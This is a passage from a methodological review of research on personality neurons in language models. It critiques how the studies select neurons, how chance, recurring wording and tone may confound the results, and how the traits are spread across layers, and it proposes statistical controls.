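Zheng and colleagues select a neuron only if $d$ is above 0.8 or below −0.8 and the size of $s$ is in the top 0.5%. They consider only layers 12 to 31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the two poles form clearly separate clusters.

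A $d$ of 0.8 is conventionally called "large", though *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* describes the convention as arbitrary. For a single neuron, 0.8 isn't very impressive. *Not normal* (Perugini, Calignano and Pastore, 2026) gives formulas for converting $d$ into more intuitive quantities. If the values for each pole follow a bell curve with the same spread, then at $d = 0.8$ a random high-pole prompt produces a higher value than a random low-pole prompt 71% of the time ($\Phi(0.8/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution). This probability is the AUROC, for which 50% is chance. The two curves share 69% of their area ($2\Phi(-0.4)$). In simulations, Perugini and colleagues found that $d$ held up well on skewed data but that the converted figures could be badly off. A neuron's values may well be skewed, so these percentages are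 only a rough guide.

The requirement on $d$ removes almost no neurons. Layers 12 to 31 contain 286,720 MLP neurons, and 0.5% of that is about 1,434. Zheng and colleagues end up with between 1,407 and 1,433 neurons per trait, so the requirement removed at most about 27 for each trait. In effect, DPN-LE selects the neurons with the largest raw differences, which favours neurons whose values are already large.

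The intervention adds a multiple of the recorded difference to each selected neuron and leaves the others alone:

$$h_j' = h_j + \gamma s_j$$

To move the model towards the low pole, Zheng and colleagues subtract instead. They don't need a separate rule for low-pole neurons, because $s$ is negative for these neurons, so adding it lowers their values. In the example above, a $\gamma$ of 1 adds 0.5, which would take the neuron from its average for introverted prompts to its average for extraverted ones. This is a milder change than NPTI's, which depends on the neuron's highest values rather than the gap between its averages for the two characters. A second version of DPN-LE also multiplies the change by a weight between 0.75 and 1, which is higher for neurons with a larger $d$.

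The added amount is the same at every token, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. The block multiplies its hidden layer by $W_2$, and

$$(h + \gamma s)W_2 = hW_2 + \gamma sW_2$$

where $s$ is zero for every neuron outside the selected set. The second term doesn't depend on the text at all. DPN-LE therefore does the same thing as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream in each of the 20 layers. The selected neurons determine which vector that is, but the same result could come from a method that never mentions neurons. If the model becomes more extraverted, this is evidence that the combined vector matters, and only indirect evidence about any neuron that went into it.

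### Comparing the numbers

Zheng and colleagues counted the neurons that each method selects in Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Trait | NPTI, high pole | NPTI, low pole | DPN-LE, high pole | DPN-LE, low pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 28,193 | 31,790 | 728 | 701 |
| Conscientiousness | 10,278 | 16,997 | 703 | 719 |
| Extraversion | 27,427 | 24,519 | 728 | 705 |
| Agreeableness | 21,008 | 21,083 | 661 | 746 |
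| Neuroticism | 19,211 | 16,313 | 733 | 696 |
| Average | 21,223 | 22,140 | 711 | 713 |

DPN-LE's sets are about a thirtieth the size of NPTI's. Both methods change the high-pole and low-pole neurons together, so a typical NPTI intervention involves about 43,000 neurons (9.5% of the model's MLP neurons), while a typical DPN-LE intervention involves about 1,400 (0.3%).

The average of 711 follows from the decision to keep the top 0.5%, so it doesn't estimate how many neurons a trait needs. That decision also explains why the numbers are so similar across traits. NPTI's numbers can vary because its threshold is a fixed difference in firing rate. They suggest that the model's activity changes more between an open and a closed character than between a conscientious and an unconscientious one, although this could depend on how extreme the descriptions are. DPN-LE shows that changing 0.3% of the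 neurons can alter the personality in the model's answers, though its trait scores are somewhat lower than NPTI's on average.

Zheng and colleagues' two criteria can't support their further claim that the neurons they found are specific to personality, with those for general language processing left out. Both criteria compare one character with its opposite, and neither tests what a neuron does when the model is solving an equation or translating a sentence. The high-pole and low-pole sets necessarily have no neurons in common, since no number is both above 0.8 and below −0.8.

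### What the contrast measures

NPTI and DPN-LE are sensitive to which end of a trait is present, which scoring on questionnaire items largely misses. Harada and Hamada treat both "Is outgoing, sociable" and "Tends to be quiet" as positive examples, but NPTI and DPN-LE put such descriptions on opposite sides of a subtraction. A neuron that responds equally to talk of parties and talk of solitude has a difference near zero, so neither method selects it. A neuron with high activation for outgoing people and low activation for quiet ones would rank well in both methods, but not in a ranking based on the BFI-2 items. Subtraction and questionnaire scoring could therefore produce quite different lists of "extraversion neurons" for the same model without either list being wrong.

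NPTI also measures neurons while the model writes answers, which can run to a paragraph or more. This is closer to behaviour than a one-word classification, and it seems the better time to measure them if the aim is to change how a model talks. DPN-LE falls in between, because it measures neurons after the model has been told whom to play but before it has written anything.

The contrast has its own weakness, because it never compares one trait with another. An NPTI neuron for extraversion only has to fire more often for the extravert than for the introvert, whereas a BFI-2 neuron's activations have to rank Extraversion items above items about tidiness, worry, kindness and curiosity. A neuron that fires more in upbeat, confident prose could easily qualify for the high pole of Extraversion, the high pole of Agreeableness and the low pole of Neuroticism, and it would get a different name in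 each.

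## Could a selected neuron reflect chance or wording?

A neuron can get onto a list of personality neurons for reasons that have little to do with personality. It may have activated strongly on a dozen statements by chance, or it may respond to a word that recurs in those statements, to the label the model is about to write, or to an anxious or cheerful tone. Chance is mainly a problem for Harada and Hamada, who use only 60 statements, and tone for Deng and colleagues, who compare whole answers.

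### Luck among 458,752 neurons

Llama-3-8B-Instruct has so many MLP neurons that some will rank the 12 Extraversion items near the top even if their activations have nothing to do with extraversion. Suau and colleagues expected some units to do well "given the large search space", but a large search also finds more units that do well only by chance.

We can estimate how well the lucky ones would score. AUROC, the chance that a random positive item outranks a random negative one, is more convenient here than AP because its distribution on pure noise is simple. With $P$ positives and $N$ negatives (here 12 and 48), the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is

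$$\sqrt{\frac{P+N+1}{12PN}} = \sqrt{\frac{61}{12\times 12\times 48}} \approx 0.094$$

If we treat the distribution as normal, pure noise would produce these scores:

| Neurons selected for one trait | Lowest AUROC in the set, on pure noise |
|---|---|
| Best single neuron | 0.93 |
| Top 1,000 | 0.77 |
| Top 10% | 0.62 |
| Top 30% | 0.55 |

This is a rough approximation and doesn't come from any of the studies. The normal curve slightly overestimates the extremes, and an exact calculation lowers the first two figures to about 0.90 and 0.76. Neurons in the same layer also receive the same input, so high scores that arise by chance tend to occur in groups. This doesn't change the average number of neurons that score high by chance, but the number in any one case could be well above or below it.

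Noise alone could fill the whole top 1,000 with neurons that have an AUROC of at least 0.77. At 0.77, a random Extraversion item outranks a random other item about three times out of four. To reach the top 30%, the set that Harada and Hamada use in their interventions, a neuron would need only 0.55, which is barely better than chance.

The chance that even one of the 458,752 neurons gets a perfect score by luck is about one in three million, because there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose which 12 of the 60 items come first. The risk that a selected neuron reflects chance therefore depends on its actual score, but Harada and Hamada don't give AP values for the neurons they select. They also don't repeat the ranking with shuffled labels, and they use held-out items to test only the probes, not these neurons.

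We could use the scores to estimate how many of the selected neurons were selected by chance. If 5,000 neurons had an AUROC above 0.77 for Extraversion, noise would account for about 1,000 of them, or a fifth. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a more formal version of this reasoning to features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features out of many. The method compares each feature with a synthetic copy that has no link to the label, and limits the expected share of false positives among 129 selected features to 10%.

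The original expert-unit method was much less likely to select units by chance because it used more text. Suau and colleagues required at least 100 positive and 100 negative sentences. With sets of that size, the best of their 414,720 units would reach an AUROC of only about 0.69 by chance, so chance can't explain units that scored 0.95 or more.

Pure noise can't plausibly explain all of Harada and Hamada's neurons either. Their probes identify the trait of held-out items well, so the residual stream contains information about it. Each neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum of values that come from that stream, so many neurons must pick up some of this information. We don't know how many of the roughly 137,600 neurons in the largest set do so to any useful degree.

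Luck can also make the neurons for different traits look more separate than they are. A neuron's AUROC values for the five traits always average 0.5, so one that scores high for Extraversion by luck tends to score low for the others. If the scores for two traits were independent, 1% of neurons would be in the top 10% for both, but with pure noise only about 0.4% would be.

Soto and John faced a similar problem when they built the BFI-2. They used the answers of 1,000 people to choose its 60 items from a pool of 110, and warned that results from those same people might benefit from "inadvertent capitalization on chance", so they evaluated the questionnaire on two new samples, of 1,000 and 470 people. Harada and Hamada choose neurons from several thousand times as many candidates, so a fresh test matters even more. They could select neurons using six items per trait and test them on the other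 six without running the model again, although new items would be better.

### One label for both poles

Even if a neuron passes that test and does rank Extraversion items above the rest, it may not track how extraverted the described person is, because Harada and Hamada give ordinary and reverse-keyed items the same label. A neuron that responds to a single facet may likewise not track the person's level of that facet, since two of the four items in every facet are reverse-keyed in the scoring key that LCBC provides.

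The problem is even clearer with AUROC than with AP, because a neuron that tracks the level perfectly has an AP of 0.58 but an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the average for noise. A neuron that tracks introversion perfectly would get the same two scores. A list of Extraversion neurons could therefore include both, although they respond to opposite kinds of people.

Balanced keying cancels out acquiescence in a person's score and lets researchers measure how strong such habits are. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) used it to compare 56 language models with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. A habit of choosing high or low numbers regardless of the item explained 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people.

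Meyer and colleagues studied answers, but their arithmetic also works for neurons. Let $\bar a_f$ and $\bar a_r$ be a neuron's mean activations on a trait's ordinary and reverse-keyed items, and $\bar a_o$ its mean on items for the other traits. Then

$$\text{level} = \frac{\bar a_f - \bar a_r}{2}, \qquad \text{subject} = \frac{\bar a_f + \bar a_r}{2} - \bar a_o$$

If a neuron responds to extraversion as a topic, its first value is near zero and its second is large. The reverse is true if it responds to the level of extraversion.

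Harada and Hamada could compute both values from the activations they recorded, but 12 items are too few to identify level neurons reliably. There are 924 ways to divide 12 items into two groups of six, so about 500 of the 458,752 neurons would by chance have higher activations for all six outgoing statements than for any of the six quiet ones. A longer questionnaire would help, such as the one Meyer and colleagues used, which has 33 ordinary and 27 reverse-keyed items for Neuroticism alone.

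### The label the model is about to write

It is not obvious that the meaning of a trait's two poles would make a single neuron respond to both. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, compared every pair of 50 Big Five items using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Items keyed to opposite poles of the same trait had an average similarity of 0.58, and items from different traits averaged 0.57. In these embeddings, a statement about a talkative person is about as close to one about tidiness as to one about a quiet person. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) describes a related problem, in which embeddings miss the negative correlation between items such as "I am meticulous" and "I am rather careless" because they contain so much general information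 about wording.

Embedding models have a different purpose from chat models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if similarity in meaning does little to group the two poles together, something else must explain why both would rank above everything else on one neuron. The neuron could represent the abstract subject. A simpler possibility is that all 12 prompts lead to the same answer.

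Harada and Hamada measure neuron activations just before the model answers, so a neuron that only helps to produce the word "Extraversion" could get a perfect AP. This risk is probably greatest in the later layers, where the model is closest to producing its next word.

One could separate the subject from the answer by looking at the model's mistakes. If the model labels "Is full of energy" as Conscientiousness, a neuron for the answer should follow the wrong label, while a neuron for the subject should respond as it does to other Extraversion items. However, 60 items may not produce enough mistakes for this. A better approach is to replace the trait names with letters and change which letter stands for which trait between runs. "Extraversion" might be B in the first run and D in the second. A neuron that helps write a particular letter would then respond to different traits in different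 runs.

Even this wouldn't rule out a neuron that becomes active whenever the model classifies a statement as Extraversion, whichever letter labels that trait. To test for that, researchers should present the statement alone, without the label list or the request to classify it, and measure the neurons' activations at its last token. A neuron that is still most active on Extraversion items doesn't depend on the classification task.

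Finding a neuron that tracks the answer would still be a valid result about classification, but the neuron would represent a word or a decision, which is much less than "psychological concept neuron" suggests.

### Words that recur in the items

A neuron could also score highly by responding to a particular word. The word "others" is in eight of the 12 Agreeableness items in EMERGE's list, including "Tends to find fault with others", "Starts arguments with others" and "Is polite, courteous to others". It is in only one of the 48 items for the other traits, "Prefers to have others take charge". A neuron that responded to this word and otherwise ranked the items at random would have an average AUROC of about 0.82 and an AP of about 0.73 for Agreeableness. That is above the cutoff for the top 1,000 on pure noise, even though the neuron has no information about kindness or rudeness.

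Reading the neurons at the final token doesn't solve this, because attention can carry information forward from a single earlier word.

Other traits have weaker versions of the same problem. Three Negative Emotionality items contain "emotional", "emotionally" or "emotions", which nearly match the label, and one Extraversion item contains "introverted". Three Open-Mindedness items mention art or artistic interests, and the reverse-keyed items for that trait often state a lack of something, as in "Has few artistic interests" and "Has little creativity".

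Paraphrases would show whether a neuron depends on such words. For example, "Is polite, courteous to others" could become "Has good manners". *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales* (2026) used ChatGPT to rewrite reverse-keyed items towards the high pole before embedding them, because text encoders may treat words such as "not" and "never" as important features of a sentence. For neurons, it would be better to keep both versions and compare them. If "Tends to be quiet" becomes "Tends to be talkative", a level neuron should change its value substantially and a subject neuron should not.

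### Tone in the characters' answers

Chance is a minor problem for NPTI, Deng and colleagues' method, because it uses so much text. Even with 10,000 independent tokens per character, the standard error of the difference in firing rates would be at most 0.7 percentage points. Tokens in the same answer aren't independent, but with about 36,000 questions per trait, a gap of 10 points is very unlikely to be noise.

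The gap may have more to do with how the characters talk than with their personalities. In one example from Deng and colleagues, a model is asked whether it would lend a friend money it had saved for a personal goal. When they prompt the model to be neurotic and agreeable, its answer begins "Ugh, I don't know". When they change the neurons instead, the answer begins "Ugh, my mind is racing!" and continues with a series of "what if" questions. Changing the neurons reproduces an anxious way of talking, but we would expect that whether the neurons track neuroticism or only its usual vocabulary.

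A neuron can easily qualify because of style alone. Suppose a neuron fires on every token inside a question and nowhere else, and that questions make up 30% of the tokens in the anxious character's answers but only 5% in the calm one's. Its firing rates would differ by 25 percentage points, more than twice the threshold, so it would be labelled a neuroticism neuron.

Sentiment is a likely source of such differences. Agreeable answers are probably more positive than disagreeable ones, so neuron 12,975, which Deng and colleagues liken to the 2017 sentiment unit, may respond to sentiment rather than agreeableness.

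An enthusiastic tone is arguably part of Extraversion, since the BFI-2's scale for that trait includes the item "Shows a lot of enthusiasm". That gives some reason to call a neuron for enthusiastic writing an Extraversion neuron. But the neuron would cover only part of one facet of the trait, and people can also be enthusiastic about spending time alone.

To separate the effects of choice and tone, researchers could write answers that combine each choice with each tone. For the question about exercising in a group or alone at home, two answers would choose the group, one cheerfully and one in a flat tone, and two more would choose home in the same two tones. All four should be about equally long and use similar words. The researchers would then feed the answers to the model and record how strongly each neuron activates. A neuron for extraversion should respond mainly to the choice, and a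 neuron for style mainly to the tone.

Studying more topics wouldn't solve the problem on its own. Wei and colleagues look for neurons separately in each of 30 topics, but they use the same character descriptions and questions as Deng and colleagues. If the extraverted character sounds cheerful in every topic, a neuron for cheerful prose could be selected in all 30.

### Controls and null models

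The controls below would test each of these explanations:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled trait labels | Luck | Shuffled labels give about as many high-scoring neurons as the real ones |
| New items | Luck | The selected neurons' average AUROC falls to about 0.5 |
| Another questionnaire | Features of the BFI-2 in particular | Scores fall on the other questionnaire |
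| Items rewritten to the opposite pole | Subject, not level | Activation stays about the same |
| No label list | The coming answer | The neuron no longer favours one trait |
| Paraphrases | Particular words | Scores fall although the meaning is the same |
| Matched wording | Tone | The difference between characters disappears |

Shuffling the labels is the standard check for chance results, but it can be too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026) found this problem in networks trained to solve physics equations. Its concepts varied smoothly across space, and shuffling destroyed the smoothness, so every concept passed easily. The study instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as comparisons. Questionnaire items pose a similar problem because statements about the same trait tend to share words. Shuffling breaks up these groups, so a neuron that responds to the word "others"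 would easily pass.

A harder test is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the analysis did not correct for the number of regions tested. The 2025 paper trained probes to detect sentiment in film reviews from the activations of BERT, an early transformer, and of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, and a probe can use those differences to detect sentiment.

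*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with sparse autoencoders. In many settings, features from random transformers had interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained ones. However, the random models' features tended to respond to just one or a few tokens and, unlike the trained model's features, didn't become more varied in later layers. The paraphrase test is useful here because it shows whether a neuron responds to more than a few particular words.

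Researchers could also run a test that falls between shuffling labels and randomising the whole model. They would keep Llama's residual stream unchanged and replace each column of $W_1$ with a random vector of the same length. If the traits already form separate clusters in the stream, many random columns will distinguish them to some extent. The real neurons would have to score higher than the random ones before we could say that training had made them selective for a trait.

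Large sets of neurons need to be compared with random sets of the same size. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, ranked neurons by how useful they were for labelling words, then kept 20% and removed the rest. For parts of speech in BERT, accuracy was 90% with the top 20% and 28% with a random 20%. For a more complex set of grammatical labels, the figures were 75% and 71%, so the ranking made little difference. Personality may be closer to the more complex labels, and Harada and Hamada don't report an intervention on a random 30% of neurons.

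Durrani and colleagues also tested classifiers on random tags, one assigned to each word. A classifier that used all of BERT's neurons learned these tags with about 82% accuracy. With only the 400 neurons selected for parts of speech, accuracy fell to about 64% on the random tags but stayed at 96% on the real ones. The difference in accuracy between real and random tags was a better guide to the selection than accuracy on real tags alone.

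Most of these controls take little compute. Shuffling the BFI-2 labels doesn't require running the model again, because the activations stay the same and only the ranking has to be scored again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 shuffles are enough for a basic test. If the real labels do better than all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

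## Where do the neurons lie, and does each serve one trait?

A neuron's layer gives a clue to what it does. Early layers work on vectors that are still close to the input words, and the last layers prepare the choice of the next word, so neurons for recognising a trait might sit earlier than neurons for expressing it. The studies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, do find their signals at different depths, but they also measured different things:

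| Measurement | Contrast | Position in the text | Where the signal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and Hamada's probes | Five traits | Final token of the prompt | From about layer 6 to the end |
| Harada and Hamada's neurons | Five traits | Final token of the prompt | Mainly layers 6–11 and 16–19 |
| Zheng and colleagues' plots | Two opposite characters | Last token before the answer | From layer 12 |
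| Deng and colleagues' neurons | Two opposite characters | Every token of the answer | Mostly deeper layers |

### Four measurements of depth

Harada and Hamada's probes classify statements by which of five traits they are about, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. In every model they tested, accuracy climbs steeply, levels off about a fifth of the way through the layers and stays high to the end. Models with 2 or 3 billion parameters have almost the same curve as models with 7 or 8 billion. Harada and Hamada suggest that the task depends on common vocabulary and evaluative language, which small models also learn well. That is plausible, but the same explanation would fit a probe that relied on a few telltale words.

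The early rise in accuracy, at about a fifth of the model's depth, may show only where information about the statement reaches the end of the prompt. If the final token is the end of the full prompt, it is the same for all 60 statements. Its vector is then identical every time before the first attention step, and a probe can only guess. Accuracy rises as attention brings in information about the statement. The model may have worked out what the statement is about some layers earlier, at the statement's own tokens.

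Harada and Hamada took the top 1,000 neurons for each trait and counted how many were in each layer. An even spread would put about 31 in each layer, but the neurons were concentrated in two bands, at layers 6–11 and 16–19. The authors suggest that the model organises cues about the trait in the earlier band and reuses them in the later one. Chance could also produce such bands, because neurons that rank highly by luck tend to share a layer. Repeating the count with shuffled labels would show how often this happens.

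The traits also differ in where their neurons lie. Neurons for Agreeableness are common in the earliest layers, while those for Negative Emotionality and Open-Mindedness are scarce there and become more frequent later. Harada and Hamada link the early Agreeableness neurons to instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, because it rewards cooperative answers. A more mundane explanation is that these neurons respond to the word "others", which recurs in the Agreeableness items. We would expect neurons that respond to single words to be in early layers. Testing a base model, which has had no instruction tuning, would help to decide between these explanations, because if it has the same early neurons, tuning didn't create them.

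Deng and colleagues found most of their personality neurons in the deeper layers. They suggest that more complex knowledge emerges deeper in the model, and connect this with earlier research in which the last few MLP blocks mattered most for editing conceptual knowledge. This suggestion doesn't fit well with Harada and Hamada's probes, which can already tell the traits apart by layer 6. Their method could also explain the result, because Deng and colleagues count firing at every word of the answer. If two characters use different words, the firing will differ most in the deeper layers, where the model is choosing those words.

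Zheng and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot their prompts along the directions in which the prompts' vectors vary most. In Llama, prompts for opposite characters form separate clusters from layer 12 onwards, and the separation grows with depth. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, the separation starts at layer 14. They searched for neurons only in those layers, so we can't tell from the positions of the selected neurons whether earlier layers contain any.

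### Does recognition come before expression?

Harada and Hamada explain the different depths by saying that a model can recognise a trait early but needs later layers to express it. The best evidence for this is that their plots and those of Zheng and colleagues show opposite trends. Harada and Hamada plotted their 60 statements in two dimensions using UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together. The five traits are most distinct in the shallow and middle layers and mix more with depth. In Zheng and colleagues' plots, the opposite characters move further apart with depth. It looks as if the subject of a statement becomes less prominent in later layers while the character to be played becomes more prominent.

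However, the two sets of plots come from different places in the model. Harada and Hamada plot the residual stream, while Zheng and colleagues plot the hidden layer of the MLP. Two-dimensional plots can also hide information about the traits. Harada and Hamada's probes still do well in the deep layers, where the traits look mixed in the plots. A trained probe might likewise have separated Zheng and colleagues' characters well before layer 12, because PCA shows the largest variation, which may come from the subject of the question.

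The explanation also compares where one signal starts with where another peaks. Harada and Hamada stress how early the probes start to work, but in the persona studies they cite, the signal is strongest in middle or late layers. Their own signal is also strongest in the middle, since probe accuracy in Llama peaks at layer 16 and one of the two bands of neurons begins there. Comparing only the peaks removes much of the gap.

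Zheng and colleagues' measurement is hard to reconcile with a simple division between recognising and expressing. They record activations before the model has written a word, yet the characters separate in later layers than the traits do in Harada and Hamada's probes. Expression may already have begun at the last token of the prompt, where the model prepares the first word of its answer. But Harada and Hamada also measure just before an answer, so their task would then involve expression too.

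Treating recognition and expression as separate modes has a deeper problem, because a transformer's activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token. If a model writes an answer and a researcher feeds the same prompt and answer back in, the activations are the same apart from rounding. Reading and writing can therefore differ only in the instructions, the text and the position researchers measure.

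A causal test would be more informative than another map of where the neurons lie. Researchers could change the activations in one block of layers at a time and measure both the label the model gives a statement and the choices it makes in character. If Harada and Hamada's explanation is right, changes to early layers should mainly affect the labels, and changes to late layers should mainly affect the choices. The evidence shows that the subject of a statement is available from the early layers onward, but it is much weaker on whether expression begins later.

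### How much the traits share

Whatever their depth, the neurons could each belong to one trait or be shared among several. Harada and Hamada took the top 10% of neurons for each trait and compared the sets using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two random sets would also share some neurons. If each contains a fraction $p$ of the model's neurons, the expected coefficient is about $p/(2-p)$, or 0.053 for $p = 0.1$. In Llama, two such sets would each contain about 45,900 neurons and share about 4,600. Harada and Hamada divide the observed coefficient by the random one, so a result of 1 means the overlap is what chance would produce. If two traits shared only 2,300 neurons, the result would be about 0.49.

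The normalised overlap is far below 1 for all ten pairs of traits. Harada and Hamada conclude that the sets are largely separate and that many neurons are tied mainly to a single trait. But 1 is the wrong benchmark, because the traits compete for the top places in the same ranking. Pure noise would put 0.4% of neurons in the top 10% for both of two traits, which is a normalised overlap of roughly 0.37. Neurons that respond to nothing would therefore appear to specialise, and a pair of traits with an overlap of, say, 0.6 would share more neurons than noise predicts.

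The scoring also penalizes neurons that serve several traits. Suppose a neuron responds equally to Extraversion and Agreeableness, and its top 24 statements alternate between them. Its average precision (AP) is about 0.59 for one trait and 0.50 for the other, while a neuron that responds to only one of them can reach 1. A neuron that responds equally to all five traits scores even lower. It might be highly active for any description of a person and inactive for recipes and weather reports, but its AP would be at chance for every trait because the BFI-2 contains only descriptions of people.

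Harada and Hamada acknowledge part of this, noting that their procedure is designed to find neurons that distinguish one trait from all the others. They suggest searching directly for neurons that respond to combinations of traits, such as Agreeableness with Conscientiousness. Such a search would also need statements unrelated to personality.

### The missing metatraits

The Big Five traits are partly correlated in people, and psychologists often group them into two broader metatraits. Stability combines Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and low Negative Emotionality, and Plasticity combines Extraversion and Open-Mindedness. If neurons reflected this structure, traits in the same group should share more neurons than traits in different groups.

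Agreeableness and Conscientiousness both belong to Stability, but their neurons overlap relatively little, while Extraversion's neurons overlap comparatively heavily with those of several other traits. Neuron overlap therefore doesn't follow the correlations between traits in people. Harada and Hamada argue that the two need not match, and their reasoning holds up. Kind people also tend to be dependable, but it doesn't follow that sentences about kindness resemble sentences about dependability, or that a model should process both with the same neurons.

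The test could hardly have found the metatraits anyway. A neuron that tracked Stability perfectly would be most active for statements about kind, dependable or calm people, least active for statements about rude, lazy or anxious ones, and in between for the rest. Because Harada and Hamada count both ends of a trait as positive examples, this neuron's expected AUROC would be 0.5 for each of the three traits, as it is for a neuron that tracks the level of a single trait. It would probably be in none of the three sets, so a model could have thousands of Stability neurons without any sign of them in the overlap figures.

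To look for metatraits, researchers would need to score neurons by the level of each trait, using the difference between ordinary and reverse-keyed items. They could then check whether neurons that track high Agreeableness also track high Conscientiousness and low Negative Emotionality. Even if they clearly did, the neurons might only be tracking approval, since "kind", "dependable" and "calm" are all compliments.

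### A change of character affects much of a layer

Zheng and colleagues' figures give a very different impression of how specialised neurons are. They counted the neurons with a Cohen's $d$ above 0.8 or below −0.8 between opposite characters, which is conventionally a large effect. The counts are for the first layer with clear separation in each model, layer 12 in Llama and layer 14 in Qwen:

| Trait | Llama, layer 12 | Qwen, layer 14 |
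|---|---|---|
| Openness | 40.5% | 50.1% |
| Neuroticism | 29.2% | 36.4% |
| Extraversion | 28.8% | 42.1% |
| Conscientiousness | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Agreeableness | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| Average | 28.9% | 39.8% |

The Llama percentages add up to 144%, so the sets must overlap. At least about 11% of the layer must qualify for more than one trait, and the share would be that low only if every shared neuron qualified for all five. If the traits were independent of each other, the share would be about 45%. In Qwen the percentages add up to 199%, so at least about 25% of the layer must qualify for more than one trait.

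Zheng and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for each character, so chance can't explain these numbers. But the numbers don't show that 29% of the layer is devoted to personality. Every neuron in a layer takes its input from the same residual stream, through its own weights. If the instruction to play an extravert moves that stream in one consistent direction, every neuron whose weights are sensitive to that direction will shift, including neurons that usually respond to dates or French verbs. Cohen's $d$ also divides the shift by the neuron's spread over these prompts, so a tiny but consistent shift can give a large $d$.

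Zheng and colleagues call the neurons in their final selection "trait-exclusive", meaning that each neuron belongs to either the high end or the low end of a trait, but not both. They don't compare the sets for different traits, so the same neuron could be "exclusive" for several.

They also argue from the PCA plots that neurons in the area where the clusters overlap serve both personality and general knowledge. The plots can't support this, because each point is a prompt, not a neuron. An overlap means some prompts for the two characters produce similar activations, but it doesn't show what any single neuron does in other tasks.

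The broad effect and the low overlap are compatible. Harada and Hamada keep 10% of neurons per trait, however many respond, and make the traits compete with each other. Zheng and colleagues compare a character only with its opposite. Neither design properly tests whether a neuron serves only one trait. A proper test would measure the same neurons on all ten characters and on text unrelated to personality.

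Brain researchers had a similar problem with "reverse inference", which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions. Reverse inference means concluding from activity in a brain region that a person is using a particular mental function. The inference is weak because one region can take part in many functions. Likewise, if a neuron is active when the model plays an extravert or an agreeable person, and also for many cooking questions, we can't conclude from its activity that the model is playing an extravert.

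### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Until recently, many interpretability researchers would have expected this kind of sharing and concluded that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic. The standard example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

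The leading explanation was superposition. A model may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and it can do so by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons, and letting the patterns overlap. This works if few concepts are present at a time, but each neuron is then part of many patterns and has no clear meaning alone.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover those directions. An SAE, which researchers train on a model's activations, converts an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector of feature activations $f$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

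$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The function $g$ is often one that sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Each feature's column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in the model's activations. Researchers hope that a rarely active feature will correspond to one recognisable concept, and some look for the Big Five among SAE features instead of neurons.

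SAEs also have drawbacks. The rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original, so part of what the model does remains in an unexplained error term. An SAE can also split one concept among several features, and each model and layer needs its own SAE. These drawbacks seemed acceptable when individual neurons looked too hard to interpret.

### The 2026 case for neurons

Several studies in 2026 challenged that view. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* measured how many units are needed to account for a model's choice of a singular or plural verb to fit the subject. The test keeps a small set of units as they are, replaces all the others with their average values, and checks whether the model still rates the right verb as more likely. With a good method for ranking the neurons, about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were nearly enough, similar to the number of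 units needed when using SAE features.

Earlier comparisons had often favoured SAEs because they treated the output coordinates of the MLP block, after multiplication by $W_2$, as neurons. Those coordinates have no special status, and explaining the behaviour took about 100 times as many of them as hidden-layer neurons. Personality researchers already use hidden-layer neurons, so this result supports their choice of unit.

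Single neurons sometimes affected the model's output too. In the instruction-tuned version, rescaling one neuron in layer 23 was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions tested. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the answer changed from Austin to Texas. But unlike verb endings and state capitals, how an extravert would spend an evening has no single correct answer.

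In October, Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce the original evidence for superposition, now thinks that evidence was misread. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The percentages come from counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single thing.

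On this account, many neurons that look polysemantic started with one idea and expanded to related ones. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

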